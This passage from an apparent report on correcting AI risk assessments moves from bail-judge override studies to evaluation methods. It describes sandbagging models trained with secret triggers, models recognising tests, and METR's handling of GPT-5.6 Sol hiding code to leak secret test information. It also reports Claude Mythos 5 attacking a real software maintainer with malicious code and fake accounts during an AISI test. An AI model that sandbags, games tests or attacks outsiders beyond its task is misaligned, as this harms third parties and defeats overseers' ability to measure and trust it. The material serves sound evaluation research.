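Closer supervision may have prevented some of the offences that officers feared. If so, the people they moved up were riskier than their scores implied, and the officers' adjustments looked mistaken because the supervision worked. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate among overridden people was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels. But both rates count the same arrests among the same people, so they had to be equal and cannot show how many offences supervision prevented.

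An earlier study of the same system, summarised by Cohen and colleagues, found that people with overrides had about as many new arrests as others at their original risk level. This could mean that the overrides contained no useful information, or that officers correctly picked out riskier people and supervision then cancelled the extra risk.

The problem is worse when the action makes the outcome impossible. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a new crime in the city. A new arrest can show that a judge was wrong to override a score and release someone, but nothing that happens later can show that she was wrong to override it and detain someone. Leaving detained defendants out of the analysis does not solve this missing-outcome problem, because judges did not choose them at random.

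Employers' records have the same gap, since nobody sees how rejected applicants would have performed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, addressed this by comparing managers. They studied 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers and had introduced a test rating applicants green, yellow or red. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it. Managers could still make exceptions, for example by hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available.

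Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions because they had noticed something useful, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers. Hoffman and colleagues considered whether managers were accepting shorter service in exchange for workers who were better in other respects, and judged this unlikely. Their result is about managers' average hires, so some individual exceptions may still have been right.

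### Bail judges against a formula

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) gives the most careful treatment of the missing-outcome problem. It covers 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. A formula scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended detaining the riskiest 16%. Judges detained 12% of the defendants the formula would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained. Because the formula would have released far more defendants than it would have detained, the two kinds of override were about equally common.

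A strict judge who detains the riskiest defendants will tend to see less misconduct than a lenient judge, even if she predicts no better. To separate skill from strictness, the researchers compared each judge with the formula at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

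Some of those low-scoring defendants had been detained, so there was no record of how they would have behaved if released. Depending on whether all of them would have behaved well or all would have misbehaved, anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges could have done worse than the formula, which is too wide a range to be useful.

The solution relies on the judges' shift schedule, which assigned defendants to judges almost at random among people arrested at about the same time. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of cases. Angelova and colleagues took all defendants below a certain risk score. Some judges released nearly all of them, so the misconduct rate among those judges' defendants was close to the rate for the whole group, including people whom stricter judges would have detained. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against release rate, fitted a straight line, and read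 off its value at a release rate of 100%. Repeating this for many risk scores gave them the formula's misconduct rate at each release rate.

The line gives a misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants, compared with an actual rate of 15.9% among the 83% whom the judges released. Releasing everyone would therefore have produced a lower rate than the judges' selection did. The two figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved. That estimate is very uncertain, because a standard error of one point in the 14.7% becomes about six points here, but it is no evidence that the judges were detaining the right people.

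At the judges' own release rates, misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the formula. About 90% of judges did worse than the formula, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. The 69% figure is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crimes or weighted each offence by its social cost, so a different aim, such as preventing violence, does not seem to explain the judges' worse results.

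Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, ran a randomised trial of another bail score and reached a different conclusion. Showing judges the score did not make their cash bail decisions more accurate, but replacing the judges with the score would have made the decisions less accurate. Whether overrides help therefore appears to depend on the score as well as on the people using it.

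Evidence from medicine is also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which most departures from guidelines on atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, had no measurable justification, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. In another study, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients did, perhaps because they knew more.

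People also follow or override scores for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation and found that recommending leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. This fits the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences for judges, who can share the blame if they release someone on a formula's advice and it goes wrong. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges became much more likely to follow advice to detain just before they faced re-election, with little change in misconduct. An AI assessor whom colleagues will blame for a missed danger, but not for a needless restriction, has a similar reason to raise a risk rating above the measured result.

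### The judges who beat the formula

About 10% of the bail judges did better than the formula, partly through lasting skill. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. When a judge's earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate one point above the formula's, the judge's rate in the later cases was on average 0.69 points above it.

The better judges did not override less often than the others, and they did not differ clearly in experience, sex, race or politics. The only clear difference in background was that former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

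Both groups used the information in the formula in almost the same way. The researchers modeled each group's decisions using only that information, and the two models performed about equally well, though slightly worse than the original formula. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so they must have gained something from facts outside the formula. The other judges did worse than their model, and the extra facts mostly led them into error.

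Several differences between the weaker and better judges suggest how this happened. The weaker judges were less willing to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release defendants whose files noted a warning sign such as a threat to others, which did predict misconduct. They also relied more on cash bail, which requires guessing what a defendant can afford, while the better judges more often ordered supervision or addiction treatment. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to race, and the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

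The weaker judges also seem to have overreacted to memorable events. After they heard a case in which a defendant already on pretrial release had been arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate barely changed after such cases. Both estimates are imprecise, so the difference between the groups may be partly due to chance. An AI evaluator who has just read about a serious incident with one model could make the same mistake when rating another.

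These findings support letting some people override a score and not others, but choosing those people takes a lot of data. The judges had about 600 cases each on average, and Angelova and colleagues still considered most individual estimates too imprecise to rate a particular judge. Few AI assessors will ever have 600 comparable cases. According to Helmus, experts tend to become reliable when they have a predictable environment, plenty of practice and prompt feedback, and AI assessors lack these conditions too.

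### Warnings that lead to action

When people act on a risk assessment, they don't see what would have happened if they had acted differently. If an assessor raises an AI model's risk rating and the developer withholds the model, nobody learns whether releasing it would have caused harm. If she lowers the rating, the developer might release the model with few safeguards, and a serious incident could then prove her wrong. A reviewer who counts only visible harms will therefore find mistakes only among the lowered ratings.

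The bail study's method would be hard to apply to frontier AI models. It requires many similar cases, nearly random assignment of cases to decision-makers, and some decision-makers who release almost everyone. There are few frontier models, developers choose who assesses them, and releasing a dangerous model to collect data would be indefensible. For less serious harms, a developer could give randomly chosen groups of users slightly different safeguards and compare how often misuse occurs.

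For severe harms, an assessor can at least turn her reason for an override into a prediction that someone can check without releasing the model. If she raises a cyber rating because she expects the model to break into a harder network with better supporting software, the evaluator can build that software and test the model with it on an isolated network. A failure would be evidence against her adjustment, whereas a year without attacks would not be if the model had been withheld. The experiment could not test her judgment about whether criminals would have used the model.

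## Experiments on how far AI test scores are off

An evaluator who thinks a test understated a model's ability can give the model better tools and test it again. The change in score measures part of the needed correction, so she has less to guess. Researchers have run such experiments on weak elicitation and evaluation awareness, and have compared automatic scores with the opinions of people who might use the model's work.

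### Gains from better elicitation

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the usual methods. Evaluators write prompts that encourage a model to break a task into steps, give it tools such as a command line, or build a scaffold in which it revises its own work. They can also use more computing power by generating several answers and choosing the best, or by having several copies of the model criticise each other. Some evaluators train the model further on examples of the task. An evaluator measures the gain from any of these methods by running the same model on the same tasks with and without it.

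Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare, because ten points may be easy to get on one and very hard on another. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase the model's training compute to get the same improvement. If a score rises by *b* points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and a method adds *g* points, then

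$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = 10^{\,g/b}$$

With *b* at 10, a scaffold that adds 7 points gives a gain equivalent to about five times the compute, and one that adds 13 points gives a gain equivalent to about twenty times. Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results and found that most methods improved performance more than a fivefold increase in compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. AISI gives a similar range of five to twenty times.

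An assessor needs to know *b* to turn that range into a correction. On a benchmark where *b* is 30, gains of five to twenty times would add 21 to 39 points instead of 7 to 13. The 2023 figures also come from models that developers had barely trained to use tools, and a scaffold may add less to a model that already uses tools well. Barnett and Thiergart think this could happen but call the prediction very uncertain.

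Individual gains can be far larger. Barnett and Thiergart report that a better scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a test of exploiting software flaws from 5% to 71%, and that with this scaffold the model reached 100% when it could try several times. The 100% is the better estimate for an attacker who can see which attempt worked and loses little when an attempt fails, while the 71% is better for one who gets a single chance. Neither gain can simply be added to another model's score, since adding 66 points to a score of 50%, for example, would give 116%.

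Some developers now publish part of the evidence a reader needs to judge the elicitation gap. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) shows how performance changes with reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does on a problem. If the curve is still rising at the highest effort tested, the measured result probably understates what someone with more compute could get from the model. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the result is about right, because better tools might still raise the score.

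The gap depends on who is using the model, so AISI matches its elicitation to different kinds of attacker, who vary in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. Even a test with an elaborate scaffold may understate what a government could get out of a model.

Elicitation experiments can exaggerate gains too. Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts, each with a true success rate of 50%, on separate sets of 50 tasks. The best of the ten scores will average about 61%, so she will report a gain of about 11 points on average, entirely due to chance. Testing the winning prompt on new tasks removes this bias. AISI's protocol requires a suitable baseline and precautions against test material leaking into prompt development. AISI also asks staff to report failed methods as well as successful ones.

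### Models built to hide an ability

Nobody knows what score an ordinary model would get with perfect elicitation. Researchers get round this by training models to hide an ability, which is known as sandbagging. In a common design, the model answers well only when a secret trigger is in the prompt. The score with the trigger is the true value, and another team tries to reach it without the trigger. If the model scores 80% with the trigger and 30% without, and elicitation brings it to 70%, the team has recovered four fifths of the hidden ability.

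Further training has worked best for bringing out hidden ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built models that underperformed and another team tried to identify them. Prompting did not reliably bring out the hidden ability, but training on even a single correct demonstration brought it out fully. The same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score after training does not prove that a model was hiding ability. An assessor who only wants to know what the model can do can use the higher score either way.

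Newer methods change the model's internal activity instead of retraining it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested one on five kinds of sandbagging model, measuring recovery on questions not used to fit it. The method needs only about 40 paired examples of honest and sandbagging behaviour. For models with a trigger, the honest examples came from runs with the trigger switched on. An evaluator who suspects a real model of sandbagging has no trigger to switch on, and would need another source of honest examples.

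A prompt can also induce a model to fail on purpose. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 2,419 such failures. In 2,402 of them (99.3%), the model had written out reasoning about the evaluation, and replacing that reasoning with ordinary reasoning restored the correct answer. This is strong evidence that the written reasoning caused the failures. Replacing the reasoning may not work on a model that fails on purpose without writing down its plan.

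These recovery rates probably overstate how well elicitation would work on a model that had developed its own reasons to hide an ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that hidden abilities may be easier to elicit from models trained to respond to a trigger. Its experiments used ten models, all derived from one base model, and tasks with clear correct answers. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that evaluators can train a model only on tasks for which they have good examples, so training may not reveal skills beyond those of human experts.

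An assessor also can't learn from these experiments how often ordinary models sandbag, because the researchers created the behaviour. The experiments therefore support changing a dangerous-capability test by training the model beforehand, but not adding a standard number of points to a finished score to account for hidden ability.

### Behaviour in tests that models recognise

Evaluation awareness needs a different kind of experiment, since the quantity of interest is usually how a model behaves and not what it can do. Suppose a model recognises a test in a share *q* of runs, misbehaves at a rate *m*₁ in those runs, and misbehaves at a rate *m*₀ in the rest. If it would take real use to be real, the needed correction is

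$$m_0 - \left[q\,m_1 + (1-q)\,m_0\right] = q\,(m_0 - m_1)$$

With invented figures of 80% for *q*, 2% for *m*₁ and 10% for *m*₀, the measured misbehaviour rate is 3.6% and the needed correction is 6.4 points. An evaluator can't get *m*₁ and *m*₀ just by comparing runs in which the model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't, because a blatant trap may both make the model suspicious and tempt it more. Researchers have to change the model's awareness while keeping the task the same.

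Anthropic suppressed internal signals associated with fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that the model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the same result more cautiously, saying that misbehavior increased in some cases. Suppressing a signal for "suspicious content" might also make a model less careful in general, so some of the increase may have had nothing to do with tests. According to Bharadwaj, researchers at AISI and Goodfire found that newer open-weight models mention being tested more often, and that this makes them look safer than they are.

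*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open-weight models and found less uniform effects. Presenting harmful requests as hypothetical reduced outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points. Only 21 of 140 comparisons between ways of framing a request showed a significant effect, and compliance rose by up to 30 points. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results at the usual 5% level, so some of these effects are probably real.

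Nayan and colleagues conclude that benchmarks overstate safety, but their result on hypothetical requests seems to suggest the opposite. A test that reads as hypothetical would make a model look more willing to help with harm than it is when the request seems real. An assessor who assumes that every model is worse in real use than in tests therefore goes beyond the evidence.

It is also hard to know when a model is aware that it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a signal in the internal activity of six open-weight models that separated test prompts from real conversations. At the best point in each model, the signal ranked a random test prompt above a random real one more than 70% of the time. But at least 93.9% of the models' answers contained no sign of awareness, and correlations between the internal signal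 and the models' words were below 0.19. Counting how often a model mentions a test is therefore a poor basis for deciding how much to adjust its score.

Evaluators can try to make tests less recognisable instead. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on adding realistic detail to the scenario. Removing instructions that asked models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated the awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a marker when it detects a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero, and worked better than altering its internal activity. A model that has learnt to distrust such assurances might respond differently.

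Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to judge whether one frontier model was misaligned because the model so often mentioned being tested. Declining was reasonable if the evaluator had no estimate of how awareness of testing changed the model's behaviour, since they would have had to guess both the size and the direction of any adjustment.

### Tests built from real conversations

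*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI can check its predictions about a model against what happens after release. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model and cut each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model wrote the next reply, and another model graded it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers graded real conversations with the new model the same way. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

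When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation came from a test, it labeled 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% rate for real ones. It labeled 99% to 100% of conversations from ordinary tests correctly, often citing obvious signs such as an exam-style question.

The predictions were informative but imprecise. Most were within a factor of two to five of the rate observed after release. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half. OpenAI's usual test, which consists of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got 7 of the 13 right, about what random guessing would achieve.

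Evaluation awareness can't fully explain why the older test performed poorly, because its prompts also came from real conversations. OpenAI chose those prompts because they were difficult, and a new model can improve on its predecessors' worst cases without improving on ordinary ones. An assessor who attributed the whole error to evaluation awareness would be adjusting for the wrong cause.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was an underestimate of how often the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real software. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

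The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour than simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but it was not more accurate on average. It did better for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least half, and for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. Nobody knows before release which rates will change that much, so a forecaster can't use the simulation only where it works best. She could average its predictions with the previous rates and use later releases to find the best weights.

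OpenAI has since found a way to cancel part of the error. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it simulated both the new model and its predecessor and compared the results. If the simulation misses half of all cases for both models, for example, the ratio between the two results is still correct. OpenAI used this method to predict that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. When tested on the older model, the simulation was off by a median factor of 1.2. But OpenAI could not fairly score its earlier predictions for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation in the meantime. It could have done so if it had kept a copy of the old procedure.

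Outsiders can use the method with public conversations, but the estimates are less accurate. With WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. Neither source is much use for very rare failures. If a catastrophic reply occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing one.

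### AISI's replay of its own incident

During a cyber test by AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked people who were not part of it. AISI had asked the model to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network but had left its internet access on. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), 9 of the 43 runs included unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

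Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated, so an assessor might have discounted the incident on the assumption that the model would have stopped if it had known they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the model's own summary of its work just before the attack, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. The model then continued from the edited summary, while another model simulated the results of its actions so that nobody could be harmed.

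After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. That is a large reduction, but with so few runs the true rate could be between about 3% and 31%.

In this replay, evidence that the situation was real did not change the model's behaviour, but an explicit prohibition improved it. It is less certain what the model "believed" as it worked. It often reasoned that the maintainer was simulated, sometimes on weak grounds such as a file in the project meant for AI coding assistants. All the invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported that conclusion. They call this motivated reasoning and recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence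 even when a model says it is in a simulation.

The replay started just before an attack that Mythos 5 had already planned, so its attack rates are much higher than the 9 in 43 of the original test and do not show how often the model would attack in ordinary use. Anthropic's own replay has the same limitation. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs in that replay, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

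Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cyber challenges, each beginning after several failed attempts. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and the share in which it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Said tool results were fabricated |
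|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

These rates could be too high or too low. GPT-6 Astra may have attacked more freely because it thought nothing was real, in which case 32% is too high. Newer Anthropic models more often suspected that the challenge was a test of their conduct, which may have made them behave better, so their rates could be too low. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion unprompted in only 2% of runs, so the fall from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 may reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both. A single correction for evaluation awareness, applied to all eight models, would probably move some of their rates in the wrong direction.

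When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 stopped, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of the attack. Its 0% is therefore less reassuring than Opus 5's 1%, because a similar model with more skill or an easier target might go ahead.

### Automatic scores and usable work

Automatic scoring can make a model look more useful than it is. In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but when people reviewed the passing code, none of it was ready to use. It lacked adequate tests or documentation, or broke the projects' style rules. METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to finish a typical piece of passing code. The right correction therefore depends on what the score is meant to measure. The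 model finished none of the tasks on its own, but its code could still have saved a developer time.

In a larger comparison that METR published in 2026, project maintainers reviewed AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-Bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for how often maintainers reject good human work. The models had no chance to respond to criticism, as human contributors normally do, so halving the test score is probably too large a reduction when a developer can ask the model for changes.

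The same reduction could be badly wrong in a risk assessment. A company that has to maintain its software for years cares about style and documentation, but a criminal needs only an attack program that works once. METR's results come from ordinary software work, so halving a model's score on a cyber test because of them would correct for an error that the cyber test may not have. Productivity trials, which measure how much time people save, are more relevant to AI's value in a workplace.

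In OpenAI's HealthBench tests, a model's answers are graded automatically against a list of criteria. A long answer has more chances to meet them, even if a patient or doctor would find it less useful, so OpenAI corrects the scores by a formula. On HealthBench Hard, it subtracts 3.92 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. This lowers GPT-5.1's score from 41.4 to 25.4 and raises GPT-5.6 Sol's from 31.1 to 33.1, which moves GPT-5.1 from 10 points ahead to 8 points behind.

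OpenAI publishes the original scores, answer lengths and formula, so readers can undo the adjustment or choose another. They may have reason to, because the formula treats a useful extra paragraph the same as padding. An adjustment that can reverse the ranking of two models needs evidence that doctors and patients prefer the answers it ranks higher.

### Which measured errors carry over to a new model

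A measured error is useful for adjusting another model's result only if the cause is still present and has a similar effect. The figures in this table come from particular models and tests, so future errors could fall outside these ranges.

| Source of error | Measured direction and range | How well the figure transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Scores too low. Better methods were typically worth 5 to 20 times the training compute, and one cyber score rose from 5% to 71%. | Poorly. The gain depends on the benchmark, the model's training and the effort already spent. |
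| Deliberately hidden ability | Scores too low. Training recovered the full ability in auditing games, and replacing the model's reasoning corrected 99.3% of deliberate failures in another experiment. | The methods may transfer, but the recovery rates may be lower for models that sandbag for their own reasons. |
| Recognition of a safety test | Often makes models look too safe, but many effects are near zero. Changes in framing raised compliance by up to 30 points. | Poorly. Both size and direction vary between models. |
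| Belief that a target is simulated | Could make models look too dangerous. Evidence that the target was real did not change Mythos 5's attack rate. | Poorly. The replay covers one incident, and other models responded differently. |
| Differences between simulated and real use | Either direction. Most predictions were within a factor of 2 to 5, and the worst was 21 times too low. | Fairly well between similar chat models from one developer, but less well when tools or users change. |
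| Automatic scoring of software | Scores too high. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing solutions, and none of the passing code in a smaller test was ready to use. | Moderately for similar software work, poorly for cyberattacks. |
| Long answers in health tests | Usually scores too high. OpenAI's formula changed scores by between −16 and +2 points. | The formula is easy to reuse, but its effect depends on answer length and its fit to users' preferences needs checking. |

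## How scoring decisions changed METR's capability estimates

When METR calculates a time horizon, its staff have to decide how to count runs in which the model cheated. That decision changed one estimate by about 40% in November 2025, and in June 2026 it made the estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of more than 20.

### Fourteen runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, on 170 software tasks. It then used a monitor based on GPT-5 to search 385 of the runs for cheating. The monitor flagged 27 runs. Staff reviewed these by hand, confirmed cheating in 14, and scored those as failures.

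The same monitor had caught 95% of the cheating in a collection of known cases from other models. It may do worse when a new model cheats in new ways, and any cheating it misses still counts as success, which makes the estimate too high. Reviewing the flagged runs by hand kept legitimate runs from being counted as cheating, which would have made the estimate too low. Almost half of the flagged runs turned out to be legitimate.

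Staff also recalculated the time horizon without seven tasks they had identified as faulty when reviewing failed runs. The table shows all four combinations, with 95% confidence intervals where METR gave them.

| | All tasks | Without the seven faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating counted as failure | 2h 42m (1h 15m to 5h 50m) | 3h 28m |
| Cheating counted as success | about 3h 50m (upper end about 10h) | about 5h 15m (2h to 17h 24m) |

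The 14 runs were less than 4% of the runs searched, but rescoring them cut the estimate by more than an hour. METR's standard figure, 2h 42m, includes this downward correction but not the upward one for faulty tasks. An assessor who accepts both corrections should use 3h 28m, which is only about a tenth below the figure with neither correction.

METR called the upward correction "a highly biased procedure" because staff had examined only failed runs. A similar review of the successful runs might have found tasks that accept wrong answers. The cheating check catches some of these cases, but a model can also pass a badly designed test without trying to cheat.

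Removing the seven tasks raised GPT-5's estimate by the same 28%, so the ratio between the two models' estimates did not change. Keeping the tasks therefore has little effect on measuring growth from one model to the next, but it matters more for estimating how long a task the model can do.

METR later repaired the test itself, removing 15 tasks and updating 53, generally because a description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring contained errors. On the revised set, it estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at just under four hours. The revision also added 73 tasks, bringing the total from 170 to 228, so the repairs may explain only part of the increase. But repairing a task makes it fairer to every model that attempts it, and doesn't require guessing what a particular model would have done.

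The choice of scaffold affected the result more than the choice of scoring. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, METR estimated a time horizon of less than an hour, though on a somewhat different set of tasks. METR used its own scaffold for the main result, which was the right choice for estimating the best the model could do.

The scoring of those 14 runs affected METR's estimate, but none of the four figures in the table would have changed its conclusion. METR was assessing whether OpenAI's models could soon make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or acquire and defend the resources to run independently of people. It considered even a 20-hour horizon too low for either, partly because agents had done worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks.

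### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Seven months later, the scoring made a much bigger difference. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In some runs, for example, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

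| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What it assumes about honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model would have failed every time |
| Drop the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | It would have done as well as in comparable runs without cheating |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given | It would have succeeded every time |

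The assumptions follow from a short calculation. Suppose that on tasks of a certain length, a model succeeds honestly in a share *s* of runs, fails honestly in a share *f*, and cheats in the remaining share *k*. If it could have succeeded honestly in a fraction *θ* of the runs in which it cheated, its honest success rate is

$$s + k\theta$$

Counting cheating runs as failures sets *θ* to 0, and counting them as successes sets it to 1. Dropping the cheating runs gives a success rate of *s*/(*s* + *f*), the same result as setting *θ* to *s*/(*s* + *f*).

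In an invented example, a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in four and cheats in three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the cheating attempts are excluded and 60% if cheating counts as success. On a curve with the typical steepness used earlier (a *β* of 0.86), these rates correspond to time horizons of about 6, 11 and 26 hours.

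METR's three estimates are much further apart than these. One reason is that its fit also re-estimates the steepness of the curve each time, with little data on long tasks to constrain it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. None takes longer than 30 hours, so the estimates of 71 and 270 hours are well beyond the longest task in the test. Dropping the cheating runs also left several informative long tasks with no data, which helps explain an interval that extends past five working years.

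Counting cheating as success is the least believable treatment, because it assumes the model could have completed every task it cheated on without cheating. Dropping runs with cheating is reasonable if the model cheats for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as noticing an easy shortcut. If it cheats mainly when stuck, dropping those runs removes likely failures and makes the model look too capable. Counting cheating as failure gives a lower bound on what the model can do without cheating, provided reviewers found nearly all of the cheating.

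The choice also depends on the danger being assessed. A model that extracts hidden source code to get an answer demonstrates a skill that could be useful in a cyberattack, but this doesn't show that it can do a week of research. An assessor of cyber risk might therefore study the cheating runs as evidence of ability, though that evidence doesn't belong in a time horizon for ordinary software work.

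An evaluator could estimate *θ* by closing the loopholes and running the same tasks again. If the model then solved 20% of the tasks on which it had cheated, the evaluator could set *θ* to 20% instead of choosing between 0 and 100%. Clearer instructions might also help, since METR believes that the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat. That means the 11.3 hours partly reflects METR's prompts, and the model could have scored higher or lower with prompts that led it to cheat less.

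### Falling back on other evidence

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

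Rejecting the figures was reasonable. Two of them were far above the 20 hours that METR had considered safe in November, and even the interval around the lowest figure extended to 40 hours. Picking 11.3 hours because the standard method produced it would have given readers false confidence.

However, an assessor who uses the trend to decide whether a surprising measurement is credible will tend to dismiss a real break in the trend as a measurement problem. Detecting such breaks is one of the main reasons to test a new model. The benchmark scores are a partial safeguard, because a large jump should have shown up in them too, but they came from the company whose model METR was assessing.

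METR could have made this judgment easier to check by quantifying it. Naam describes a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. An evaluator could use this rule to publish a rough estimate with an error range, and later tests could show whether it was right. Because the rule is based on past models, the estimate would need a warning that the relationship may not hold for a new one.

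An earlier judgment of this kind held up well. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* gives METR's first estimate for the Anthropic model, with an interval of 1h 49m to 20h 25m. METR thought the upper end was too high and said it would be surprised by a true horizon of more than 20 hours. It later retested the model on the larger set of tasks and got an estimate of 5h 20m, with an upper end of about 12 hours. The upper end fell, as METR had predicted, but the retest was not independent because it reused many of the tasks.

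The judgment about GPT-5.6 Sol was harder because METR had no central estimate that it trusted. For Opus 4.5, METR had doubted only the extreme end of the interval and kept the central estimate.

METR also drew some reassurance from the cheating. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report open misbehaviour, the company would probably also detect more serious tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. The two claims are consistent, since a finding can be reassuring only if its absence would be somewhat worrying. But better training would also reduce misbehaviour, so an assessor would need evidence from inside the company to tell whether a model had improved or learned to avoid detection.

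### Correcting a fitting error

In March 2026 METR made a correction that required no opinion about any model's ability. To fit a time horizon *h* and a steepness *β*, its software is supposed to find the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable. METR discovered that the software had instead been maximising

$$C \cdot \log L(h, \beta) - \beta^2$$

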